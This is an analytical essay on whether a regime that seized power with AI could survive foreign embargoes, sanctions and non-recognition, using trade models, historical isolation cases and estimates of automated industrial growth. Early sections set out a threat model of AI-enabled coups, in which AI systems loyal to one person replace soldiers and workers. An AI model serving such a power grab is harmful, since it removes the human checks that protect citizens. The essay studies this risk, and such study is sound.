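# Could a Regime Empowered by AI Do Without Foreign Trade, Finance and Recognition?

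## What does a regime need from other countries, and what would doing without them mean?

Every modern state relies on other countries. Its firms buy goods they cannot make, its banks borrow and settle payments through banks abroad, and its officials deal with foreign governments that accept their authority. Other governments can cut all of this off with trade embargoes, financial sanctions and a refusal to deal with the rulers. An economy that neither imports nor exports is called an autarky. Progress in AI has raised the question of how close to autarky a government could get if machines did much of the work that people do now, and what it would give up by doing so.

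Suppose a small group takes power in a country with large data centres, experienced engineers and companies that build advanced AI models. The group has AI systems do much of the policing, paperwork and military planning. This makes it an AI-empowered regime, meaning a ruling group that relies on AI systems for much of the administration, production or force that people used to supply. Within weeks, foreign governments ban trade with the country, freeze the assets it keeps in their banks, and refuse to recognise the group as its government.

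The trade ban cuts off goods, such as fuel, medicines, machine tools and chips, and the know-how that comes with them. Makers of complicated machines usually also supply technicians, spare parts and software updates, and a factory that loses these can stop running long before its machines wear out. The ban also closes the country's export markets, so its firms lose the income that paid for the imports.

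The freeze cuts off a country's access to capital and means of payment. Foreign loans and investment let it import more than it currently exports. Its firms need payment networks to settle their bills, even for goods that nobody has banned. Central banks often hold their foreign reserves (foreign currency, securities and gold) in other countries, whose governments can freeze them overnight.

Refusing to recognize a regime denies it legal standing. Recognition means that other states accept an entity as a state, or a group as a state's government. After a coup, other states normally still accept the country as a state, and the dispute is over who can appoint its ambassadors, sign its treaties, borrow in its name and give orders about its property abroad.

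These losses overlap. A regime without recognition may be unable to claim its foreign reserves, and a regime without means of payment cannot buy even the goods still on offer. But foreign money is useful mainly because it buys foreign goods, so a country that needed no imports would lose much less by losing its reserves. Most of the difficulty of doing without other countries therefore comes from trade. Recognition is a partial exception, since embassies and treaties also serve a state's security.

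### Why AI raises the question

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could free a ruler from depending on people at home. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep producing, and all of them can refuse. AI systems trained to obey one person would remove that check. A head of state could stage a coup without winning over an army, and could then respond to a general strike by replacing the strikers with AI systems.

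The argument assumes AI systems well beyond those that existed in April 2025, when the three published it. These systems would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers. The three cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that larger-scale production could bring this below $1. Producing robots on that scale would itself take a major industrial effort and a supply of parts.

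Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by looking at public finance. Most governments depend on taxes from people and firms, so they gain when their citizens are educated, healthy and productive. Governments that depend on oil gain much less from this, and many neglect their populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have a similar effect, because a state that can tax a few AI companies and the firms that use their systems would no longer earn a return on schools or wages. They allow for exceptions, chiefly Norway, which had a working democracy and a competent bureaucracy before it found oil.

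Both arguments examine a regime's dependence on people at home, not on foreigners. The main text of *AI-Enabled Coups* does not discuss sanctions, imports or recognition. Other countries come in chiefly when Forethought suggests that a successful coup in the country leading in AI might let its leaders take effective control of the rest of the world, and when it recommends spreading AI development and the supply chain for computing hardware over several countries as a check. That recommendation makes sense only if a hold over the supply chain gives outsiders some power, but the paper does not apply this reasoning to a regime that has already taken power at home. *The Intelligence Curse* has no chapter on these subjects either. Drago and Laine mention in passing that oil states sell to foreign buyers. They also list the makers of chips, robots and raw materials among the few who would share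 control of AI, without asking which countries those makers are in.

A government that lives on rents depends heavily on foreign buyers. Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* defines rents as income that comes from an external source, takes little work to generate, and goes mainly to the government. In Iraq, crude oil makes up 97% of exports and brings in 90% of state income, so the government can do without most of its taxpayers because foreigners pay instead. Rents also fluctuate with events abroad. Wars in the region, for example, cut traffic through Egypt's Suez Canal by 70%. If AI revenue resembled oil revenue in every respect, an AI-empowered regime would be unusually vulnerable to being cut off by other countries.

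AI revenue could differ from oil revenue in some ways. A country cannot eat oil or build houses from it, but AI labour could in principle make many different things for use at home. Drago and Laine imagine much of an economy running in loops that bypass human consumers, with AI companies, power companies and robot makers selling to one another. If the whole of such a loop lay inside the country's borders, its revenue would not count as rent under Daoud's first condition. The main question is whether one country could contain the whole loop.

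In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers it an unlikely but serious risk that capable AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence between owners of capital and their workers. A country's productivity, scale of production and military power would then no longer depend on the size of its population, but they would still depend on chips, electricity and machines. A ruler who replaced conscripts with robots full of foreign parts would depend on foreign suppliers instead of the country's own people.

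### How dependence becomes power

The classic account of how trade gives one country power over another is the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries that trade with each other both gain, but seldom equally. Suppose a small country sends half of its exports to a large neighbour, and these make up 2% of the neighbour's imports. Stopping the trade would cause a crisis in the small country but only inconvenience the neighbour, so the neighbour can ask for favours in return for continuing it. The threat is stronger if the small country gains more from trade, meaning that it would lose more income by moving from its present trade to autarky. It is also stronger if finding other buyers and suppliers would be slower and more painful. Akimitsu (2026) sums up the idea in *Artificial Intelligence* by saying that a large state can steer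 trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence it has created.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", by which trade strengthens a country directly. In a column for interest.co.nz, Barry Eichengreen explains that a government can use trade to build up stockpiles and shift its purchases towards reliable partners, making it less open to pressure. He adds that finance played little part in Hirschman's account because international financial markets were in disarray in the 1930s. They have since become a major channel for such pressure, as Russia learned after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

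Hirschman considers pairs of countries, whereas Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, consider the networks that carry money, information and goods. These networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (their "chokepoint effect"). This gives the state power well beyond its own trade. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. The penalties had force largely because of America's position in the global financial network.

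To use a hub against other states, the state that holds it also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run it. Farrell and Newman show the difference this makes with two cases. In financial messaging, the system banks use to tell one another to move money, the United States and its allies can both monitor other states and shut them out, so long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can monitor without anyone's consent, but it lacks domestic institutions that would let it demand another state's removal. An older objection to this whole account, which Farrell and Newman trace to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, is that networks have several possible hubs, dependence runs in both directions, and lopsided positions even out as others fill the gaps. That may hold over decades, but it would be little help to a regime facing a cutoff next month.

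A chokepoint, in the broader sense that covers factories as well as networks, is a supplier or network hub so hard to replace that whoever controls it can coerce the users. Akimitsu measures how concentrated the suppliers are at each stage of making AI, using an index that carries Hirschman's name. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

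The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is. A market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500, and one with a single supplier scores 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of leading AI models scores only about 1,150. Advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into a working AI processor, scores 8,100. The machines that print the finest circuits score 10,000, and production of the metal gallium scores close to that. A country can therefore have many AI models to choose from and still depend on one firm or one foreign state for the equipment or materials needed to make AI chips.

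Akimitsu's other finding, that these inputs make up a small share of the final product's cost, matters more for a regime under embargo. If an input accounts for 1% of the cost and its price triples, the product costs 2% more, which a determined government can absorb. But if the input becomes unavailable, production stops. Estimates of harm based on a country's import bill can miss this completely, because a vital part may cost very little.

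Chokepoints can also work in the regime's favour. The United States led in AI in 2025 and is also at the centre of the financial network, so a group that seized power there would inherit some of the hubs that other governments would want to use against it. A group that seized power in a smaller country with large data centres and foreign-made chips would inherit very few.

### Three ways to withstand a cutoff

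A regime that loses a supply can live off stockpiles, make the missing thing at home, or hold something that others need. Most regimes would try all three at once, but they fail for different reasons.

A stock $S$ lasts $S/(u-h)$ months, where $u$ is monthly use and $h$ is monthly home production. If a country has a year's supply of some fuel and produces half of what it normally uses, the stock lasts two years. If the regime rations use to three quarters of normal, it lasts four. A stock only delays a shortage, which helps the regime only if it has a use for the time. Durable goods behave like stocks as well. An embargo on chips has no effect on its first day on installed compute, the AI chips already running on the regime's own territory, but its effect grows each year as those chips fail and better ones appear elsewhere.

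Import substitution means making at home what a country used to buy abroad, usually at higher cost or lower quality. AI bears most directly on this route. If automated engineers can work out a foreign process from published papers and samples, and automated workers can build the plant, the adjustment period that made Hirschman's small country so vulnerable becomes shorter. There is some evidence that the route is open. Akimitsu finds that, for the minerals with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in the ground and highest at the refinery, so much of the dependence results from where people built plants. But building a plant still takes machines, and the supply of some of those machines also has chokepoints.

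Holding something that other countries need serves a different purpose, which is to keep trade going. A regime that can inflict a loss in return may deter an embargo, split the governments behind it or find a partner willing to break it. AI could provide this leverage. Carvalho imagines a concentrated AI sector that could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a foreign country by denying it access to critical applications. He notes that this depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models. The market for models is the least concentrated part of the chain on the index above. Even when the threat works, the regime still needs the imports it has bargained for.

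### Surviving, prospering and keeping pace

"Doing without" other countries can mean several things, and a regime may manage one and fail at another.

To survive, the regime has to stay in power and keep the country fed, lit and defended. AI may make survival easier even if it replaces no imports. Sanctions put pressure on a ruler partly by hurting the soldiers, officials and business owners whose support the ruler needs. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right that loyal machines could replace these people, the people's discontent would matter less, and a regime could survive hardship that would have brought down an earlier one. Foreign governments would then have to target the machines' supplies instead.

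A regime prospers if it keeps incomes close to what they would have been with trade. It can survive for a long time with incomes far below that level, and a regime that no longer needs its population may not care much how people live.

Keeping pace with rivals who still trade is the hardest standard, because those rivals keep improving. A closed economy may grow every year and still fall behind in weapons, medicine or AI. Drago and Laine draw on work by McInnes and colleagues to argue that states have to adopt arrangements that can compete with those of other states, whatever these do to people's welfare. If that is right, a regime that only survives will be in danger later. Researchers disagree about how much a lead in AI would ease this pressure. Forethought thinks that very fast progress might give one country dominance over all the others, leaving its rivals struggling to keep up. Drago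 and Laine expect slower progress, held back by robotics, and several powers of comparable strength.

The answer also depends on what the AI can do. The systems of late 2026 write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks at a computer, but people still do most of the mining, building and repair. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Combined with capable robots, AGI would approach full automation, in which AI and robots do all the cognitive and physical work that production needs. Claims about self-sufficient regimes nearly always assume AGI with robots, and it is a mistake to apply them to the systems of 2026. There may well be a long period in which AGI exists but there are too few robots for full automation.

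How long the isolation lasts matters as much. Over months, the outcome depends on stockpiles, because hardly any new factory could be built in time to help. Over several years, stockpiles run down and machines wear out, while the first domestic substitutes become available, though they are often poor. Over a decade or more, a regime could build whole industries, but its rivals would have had the same decade with access to the world's suppliers. A regime might also be cut off when it has only AI like that of 2026, and try to reach AGI in isolation with the chips it already had, while its rivals could keep buying new ones.

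## What has cutting off trade cost countries in the past?

Economists estimate what a country would lose without trade either by calculating the loss from its present imports or by studying times when trade nearly stopped. The simplest calculations put the loss at a few per cent of income for most countries. The historical episodes show larger losses, and much of the difference seems to come from goods that countries could not make for themselves.

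### Calculating the loss from import figures

The standard formula comes from Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* They showed that, in a large class of trade models, a country's gains from trade depend on only two numbers:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \lambda^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the country's spending that goes on home-made goods. The trade elasticity, $\varepsilon$, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and home goods. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of bringing in foreign goods cuts spending on them by about 5% relative to spending on home goods. (Arkolakis and his co-authors write the elasticity as a negative number, so their exponent has a minus sign.)

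With a trade elasticity ($\varepsilon$) of 5, a country that spends 85% of its money on domestic goods would lose about 3% of its income under autarky, and one that spends 60% would lose about 10%. In the United States in 2000, imports made up 7% of spending. Arkolakis and colleagues estimate that it would lose between 0.7% and 1.4% of its income, depending on the elasticity.

These numbers look surprisingly small. Closing the border hurts a country by raising the price of foreign goods, eventually to infinity. With each small increase, buyers shift some of their spending to home goods, and the size of that shift shows how much the increase hurt them. If they switch easily, even a large shift means a small loss. In the model, real income falls by $1/\varepsilon$ per cent for every 1% rise in $\lambda$, and adding up these falls until $\lambda$ reaches 1 gives the formula.

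Using a single elasticity is a weakness because it treats all imports as equally easy to replace. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, relaxed this assumption using 2008 data for 40 countries. The average estimated loss rose from 4.4% with one industry to 15.3% with 35, and Belgium's rose from 7.5% to 32.7%. When they also included intermediate goods, which firms use to make other goods, the average reached about 27%.

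The formula for several industries shows why the estimates rise. In its simplest version, with perfect competition, it is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \prod_s \lambda_s^{\beta_s/\varepsilon_s}$$

where $\beta_s$ is the share of spending that goes on industry $s$, and each industry has its own home share and elasticity. Take a country that spends 85% of its money on home goods overall. It spends a tenth of its money on machinery and makes only a tenth of that machinery itself, while its home share in everything else is about 93%. With an elasticity of 5 throughout, the loss is nearly 6%, not 3%. If foreign machines have no close equivalent at home, so that the elasticity for machinery is only 1, the loss is about 22%. Levchenko and Zhang find that one-industry formulas understate the gains most in countries whose productivity varies most from industry to industry.

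As the home share of machinery approaches zero, the loss in this example approaches 100% of income. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare attribute such results partly to the assumption that buyers spend a fixed share of their income on each industry's goods, regardless of price. This assumption is plainly wrong for coffee, since people can drink something else, but less obviously wrong for machine tools.

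Intermediate goods raise the loss because higher import prices also make domestic production more expensive. If imported steel costs more, so do domestically built machines, which raises the cost of whatever those machines produce. In the one-industry case, the exponent becomes $1/[\varepsilon(1-\alpha)]$, where $\alpha$ is the share of intermediate goods in production costs. If that share is one half, the losses of 3% and 10% become roughly 6% and 18%.

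Even these larger figures depend on the assumption that a firm can always find some substitute if it pays enough. Economists estimate elasticities from ordinary differences in tariffs and transport costs, which firms can absorb by paying more, so the estimates are a poor guide to what happens when nobody will sell a cheap but vital part at any price. Industry averages also obscure the problem, because a country may make 90% of its own machinery and still lack the one type that its other machine makers depend on.

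### Three episodes in which trade nearly stopped or started

To check the calculations, economists look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes a country's trade abruptly while little else changes. Good ones are rare. In Microeconomic Insights, Bernhofen and Brown point out that the closed economies of the past hundred years or so have been command or war economies, where prices are a poor measure of what goods are worth to people.

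Their own case is Japan, which its rulers had closed to nearly all foreigners in the 1630s. Treaties that the Western powers imposed under military threat opened it to trade on 4 July 1859. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much extra income the Japanese would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what trade could have given them. They took the goods that Japan imported and exported in 1868–75, scaled the quantities down for economic growth since the 1850s, and valued them at the prices of the closed economy:

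$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{GDP}} \le \frac{p^a \cdot T}{\text{GDP}}$$

Here $p^a$ is the list of prices under autarky, and $T$ is the list of net imports, with exports counted as negative. The result is an upper limit because it ignores the rising cost of moving land and workers into export goods such as silk and tea. The gain was about 0.22 gold ryō per person, when output per person was somewhere between 2.4 and 4 ryō. Bernhofen and Brown concluded that trade would have added at most 8% or 9% to Japan's income.

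Woollen cloth and muskets account for nearly two thirds of that gain. Japan kept no sheep, and its weapons technology had stagnated for two centuries. The standard formula misses most of the gain. With an elasticity of 5, it gives a loss below 1%, because Japan's imports had reached only about 4% of GDP by the mid-1870s.

The estimate also leaves out the effect of isolation on Japanese technology. By the 1850s the country was spinning cotton much as Europeans had in the mid-eighteenth century and making iron by methods like those of fifteenth-century Europe. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before much foreign machinery had arrived, and they expect that the longer-run gains from trade were much larger. By the standards of the previous section, Japan survived isolation but did not keep pace. Its economy did not collapse in over two hundred years, but the country was too weak to refuse to open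 when an American naval squadron arrived in 1853.

The United States cut off its own trade for a much shorter time. In December 1807 Congress, at President Jefferson's request, stopped American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to make Britain respect neutral shipping. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) used monthly prices to calculate the cost. The home price of the main exports fell by about 27%, because farmers could not sell their cotton and flour abroad, and the price of imports rose by about a third. At those prices, what Americans got through trade in 1807 was worth $47 million more than what they gave up for it. Irwin then subtracted tariff revenue, an adjustment for unbalanced trade, and rough allowances for what producers and consumers could replace, which left a loss of $33 million, or about 5% of national income.

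Imports fell only by about half, since Congress let ships already abroad come home with their cargoes. Even so, the loss was about twice what the standard formula, with an elasticity of 5, gives for a complete end to trade. Workshops in Philadelphia began to replace some imports, making more cloth, glass, soap, lead shot and chemicals. But nearly half of America's imports had been goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which East Coast producers could not easily supply. An index of industrial output fell by 17% in 1808. The whole fall came from industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding and flour milling, while output in the infant industries that competed with imports hardly changed. The index leaves out small workshops and households, so it may miss some of the growth.

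Opposition at home ended the embargo, even though Britain had not changed its policy. The House of Representatives had approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45. Fourteen months later, New Englanders were talking of secession, merchants were increasingly ignoring the law, and the House voted 82 to 33 against keeping it.

The best modern data come from the Gaza Strip. Israel and Egypt blockaded it from September 2007, after Hamas took control, and largely lifted the strictest rules in June 2010. Imports other than energy fell by about three quarters, and exports practically ceased. *When trade stops* (Etkes and Zimring, 2014) uses the West Bank to estimate what would have happened without the blockade. Prices and consumption in the two territories had moved together before 2007, diverged during the blockade, and began to converge again once it eased. Using surveys of household spending, the paper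 calculates Gazans' loss in 2009, relative to similar households in the West Bank, at 14% to 27% of what they had spent before the blockade.

The standard formula, with an allowance for imported inputs, predicts a loss of at most 10.1% for Gaza, even if imports had stopped completely. A version that gives each industry its own elasticity predicts 24.3%, and most of the difference comes from the separate elasticities. The standard formula describes an economy that has finished adjusting, and Gaza had only three years to adjust, so Etkes and Zimring do not conclude that the formula is wrong.

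They also found that manufacturing lost a third of its workers, and those who stayed produced 37% less each. Many people moved into services, where output per worker hardly changed. Factories that had competed with imports shrank along with the exporters, even though they no longer faced foreign competition, because they too had relied on foreign materials. Garment makers bought only 1% of their inputs directly from abroad, but they depended on weavers, who imported 93% of theirs.

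The blockade was still only partial. Israel let in electricity without limit, fuel with slight restrictions, and some food and medical supplies, while smugglers brought other goods through tunnels from Egypt. Factories kept the machines they had imported earlier. The restrictions continued in looser form after 2010. Fortune (2023) reported that by October 2023 the blockade had lasted about 16 years and Gaza depended heavily on foreign aid. Hamas governed the territory throughout.

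### Four economies under longer isolation

No one has measured the cost of isolation in North Korea, South Africa, Iran or Russia as carefully as in these three episodes. That cost is hard to separate from the effects of war, bad policy and changing oil prices. But these countries had longer to build substitutes, and their experience shows which imports governments managed to replace.

North Korea has gone furthest in making self-reliance an official doctrine. Its planners developed vinalon, a textile fibre made from local coal and limestone, to reduce the need for cotton, and they built a large arms industry that eventually produced nuclear weapons. The rest of the economy ran on cheap oil and spare parts from the Soviet bloc. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, fertiliser plants and power stations ran short of both. A famine followed in the mid-1990s and killed several hundred thousand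 people or more, but the Kim family stayed in power.

China then became North Korea's main supplier, accounting for more than 90% of the North's recorded trade in recent years. In 2020 North Korea's rulers closed even the Chinese border to keep out Covid-19. Recorded trade fell by about three quarters that year, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's output fell by 4.5%. That drop is small for such a severe cut, but the country had little trade left to lose, and Chinese crude oil still arrived by pipeline. Since 2023 Russia has also supplied fuel and food in return for shells and soldiers.

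Apartheid South Africa had the engineers, money and coal to make some of its own fuel. The state-backed company Sasol turned coal into gas and then into liquid fuel, using a process that German chemists had invented in the 1920s. It opened its first plant in the 1950s and two far larger ones in the early 1980s, after the Iranian revolution ended South Africa's main supply of crude. Together the plants met perhaps a third of the country's need for liquid fuel. South Africa built them at great expense, with help from an American contractor and German technology. Traders willing to break the oil embargo supplied much of the rest of the country's fuel at a premium, and the government stored crude in disused coal mines.

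South Africa's arms industry followed a similar course. After the United Nations imposed a binding arms embargo in 1977, the state company Armscor produced artillery, armoured vehicles and missiles, and the government secretly built six nuclear weapons. Much of the conventional equipment drew on foreign designs and Israeli help, and modern combat aircraft were much harder to replace than guns.

Of these four governments, only South Africa's gave up power. It opened negotiations in 1990 and lost the 1994 election, even though the fuel plants kept running. Sanctions contributed, but so did strikes and uprisings by the black majority, foreign banks' refusal to renew loans in 1985, and the end of the Cold War. Historians disagree about how much each mattered.

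Iran has faced American sanctions of varying severity since 1979. It kept its American-built aircraft flying, developed its own missiles and drones, and built refineries to replace imported petrol, although it later imported some again as demand rose. The state's income still depended on selling oil. After the United States restored sanctions in 2018, Iran's oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day to a fraction of that. They recovered to roughly 1.5 million by 2024, nearly all of it sold to Chinese refiners at a discount. Iran's factories kept importing machinery and parts, and investigators have found Western chips in its drones. At the end of 2025 the Islamic Republic was still in power, but Iranians were much poorer than the country's oil wealth would suggest.

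Russia, under sanctions since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, is the largest economy to face them on this scale. Western governments froze part of its central bank's reserves, banned sales of advanced technology to it and later cut most of their purchases of Russian oil and gas. Output fell by only 1% or 2% in 2022 and then grew by around 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, largely because of military spending. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025. The central bank held its interest rate at 21% until June of that year to contain inflation, and the rate was still 16% in December. President Putin's hold on power did not visibly weaken.

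Much of what Russia calls import substitution has meant switching suppliers. Its trade with China reached about $245 billion in 2024, then fell by around 7% in 2025. Western-designed chips came in through traders in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey. Where Russian industry had to replace foreign parts itself, the results were often poor or late. In 2022 the carmaker AvtoVAZ sold new Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes. At the end of 2025 Russian airlines were still waiting for Russian-made replacements for their Boeings and Airbuses, which they kept flying with parts bought through other countries. China has been more successful at replacing foreign technology, but even its chip programme still relies on some foreign equipment.

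### Why the rulers lasted

Rulers often outlast large losses of income. The Kims survived a famine, and Hamas survived a blockade that cut households' consumption by up to a quarter, while the American Congress gave up its embargo over a loss of about 5%. The size of the loss seems to matter less than whether the people who bear it can force a change. New England's merchants had votes and ships, and South Africa's government needed black workers in its mines and factories. North Korean farmers had no comparable power over their government. This fits the argument that a ruler who could replace workers and soldiers with AI systems would have less to fear from hardship, though none of these governments has tried it.

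Comparisons of long-isolated countries are biased toward stubborn governments, because those that give way quickly do not spend decades under sanctions. These cases show that survival is possible, but not how likely it is.

Almost none of these countries was fully self-sufficient. Even Tokugawa Japan let in Dutch and Chinese ships, and it was a farming society that faced no rival until the end. The modern governments could all still buy from a large supplier or from smugglers and middlemen. Their domestic substitutes also depended on earlier imports, such as the machines in Gaza's workshops and the German chemistry in South Africa's fuel plants. The estimated losses therefore understate what a complete and lasting cutoff would cost a modern economy.

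The goods these countries kept importing were mostly fuel, machinery, spare parts and electronics. These are the imports that matter for an AI-empowered regime, because robots and data centres need all of them.

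## Could automated production replace imports?

Isolated countries have mostly failed to replace imports of complicated machines and parts because they lacked the factories and skilled workers to make them. Robots that could build factories and more robots might remove both shortages. Calculations from American industrial data suggest that a fully automated economy could double its output every year or two without any foreign trade. But the calculations assume that the country can already make every kind of part it now buys abroad. If a single vital part is missing, output eventually shrinks, however fast the rest of the economy could have grown.

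### How fast could a closed, automated economy grow?

The most detailed calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. An industrial explosion is the very fast growth that would follow once machines could make more machines without human labour. Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work but every industry kept its present methods.

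Binder works from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts* (Horowitz and Planting, 2006) compares one of these tables to a set of recipes. The entry for bakeries, for example, lists the dollar value of the flour, eggs and yeast they use. Economists usually treat the proportions as fixed, so that 50% more bread takes 50% more flour. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry uses.

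The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later paid for some of the work. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that in 1945 Leontief forecast the United States' steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

An economy with only one industry shows how the calculation works. Its product serves as raw material, machine and robot alike. Making one unit of output uses up $a$ units as inputs. It also takes $b$ units of capital, and a fraction $\delta$ of that capital wears out each year. After replacing both, the economy has $1 - a - \delta b$ left to turn into new capital, and every $b$ units of new capital add one unit to yearly output. If it reinvests everything, it grows at the rate

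$$g = \frac{1 - a - \delta b}{b}$$

If $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.08$, then $g = (0.5 - 0.056)/0.7$, or about 0.63 a year. New capital starts producing at once, so growth compounds continuously and output doubles in $\ln 2/0.63$, or about 1.1 years.

Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume most of what they produce. Binder puts consumption at about four fifths of American output, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. If people in the one-industry economy consumed four fifths of what was left after inputs, growth would fall from 63% to about 6% a year. Investing much more would be pointless today because nobody would be free to work in the extra factories, but robots could do that work.

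The full model has 398 industries and uses American tables for 2017. It balances the output of every industry against its uses:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists the output of each industry. The tables $A$, $D$ and $B$ list inputs used up, capital replaced and capital required, and correspond to $a$, $\delta b$ and $b$ in the simple version. Consumption and exports are both zero. Only one value of $g$ gives a solution in which every industry produces something. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

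Binder first treats labour as free and then adds the cost of the machines that replace it. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For mental work, he assumes a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. The number of workers depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates differ by up to a factor of 10,000.

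He then allows for higher mining and energy costs, construction delays, and finally people consuming some of the output. Each row below adds one of these factors to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, plants working as now | Doubling time | Growth rate, plants working day and night | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
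| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Building delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. A factory that takes a year to build ties up its materials for about half a year on average, since builders use them gradually. In the one-industry economy, a half-year wait for all new capital cuts growth from 0.63 to about 0.50.

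Robot and computing costs matter more than Binder's shorter essay suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase would make no significant difference, but his own table shows annual growth falling from 0.56 to 0.33 if plants operate as they do now. Even then, output would double in about two years, compared with decades in the United States today.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would make up nearly 20% of output and machinery 17%, compared with about 5% and about 1% in the United States today. Machinery is among the goods that sanctioned countries have found hardest to replace, so this kind of growth would depend heavily on an industry in which an isolated country is likely to be weak.

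Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using cruder tables of 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable, growth rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year). The United States' rate was 0.54, somewhat below its rate in the detailed model, so the other countries' rates may also be a little too low.

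These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. No country does, and Binder estimates that the changeover would take several years. The machine tools needed to make robots would also be scarce. In his shorter essay, electricity generation takes about four years to double after AGI arrives and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. This growth could transform a country over a decade, but it would come too late to help a regime through its first winter under embargo.

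### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had estimated similar speeds a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. It has fewer numbers than Binder's model but covers more of the path to full automation, which it divides into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Some AI systems use sensors or phones to watch each worker and give advice in real time, while others plan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double what the average worker produces, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Combined, these gains would raise output to roughly ten times its present level.

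This stage needs few new machines, which matters for a regime under embargo. But a tenfold increase in output would need far more materials, and much more machinery unless existing plants could produce several times as much per hour. The regime would also still rely on human workers, who can refuse to work. Even a much smaller gain, perhaps a doubling, could replace many simple imports.

Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, whereas the world's robot stock most recently took six years to double. One of their methods divides the annual output of American factories by the value of the capital they use. The result for 2022 was just under one half, which suggests a doubling time of about two years, and they expect skilled AI management to shorten it. Their other method starts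 with how quickly a robot would earn back its cost, then allows for the expense of building new factories quickly.

In the last stage, very small machines would assemble things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the limit on how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think the machines might eventually double in days or weeks. No such machines exist, and a regime could not count on them when deciding whether it could survive an embargo.

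The agreement between Davidson and Hadshar's estimate and Binder's is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the comparison of factory output and capital, so the two estimates partly apply the same idea to different data. The idea is sound within limits, since present factories do produce enough to replace themselves within a year or two if they can all get their inputs.

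### How the calculation counts imported parts

Binder's model has no foreign trade, so its growth rates describe a closed economy. Whether it shows that a country that now trades could become such an economy depends on how foreign goods are counted in the tables.

The American tables come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which counts the supply of a good "whether produced by domestic industries or imported". A carmaker's inputs therefore include foreign gearboxes as well as American ones. Binder requires home industries to supply all of these inputs. He treats machinery the same way, matching each type of equipment to the American industry that makes that type, regardless of who made the actual machine.

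Binder's model counts the materials, machine time and energy needed to make imported parts at home. But it assumes that American production methods can make them, with a dollar of home output replacing each dollar of imports. The tables also group goods into broad categories. They count a dollar spent on an American machine that etches silicon wafers the same as a dollar spent on a Dutch machine that prints circuits on them, because both are used to make semiconductors. The model therefore assumes that an industry able to make one machine can make the other at the same cost and without delay.

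This is more favorable to autarky than the trade models in the previous section, which allowed for some difficulty in switching from foreign to home goods. Binder in effect makes the trade elasticity infinite within each of his 398 categories. Under the standard formula, the loss from autarky is then zero by assumption, so his model cannot show what a country would lose by closing its border.

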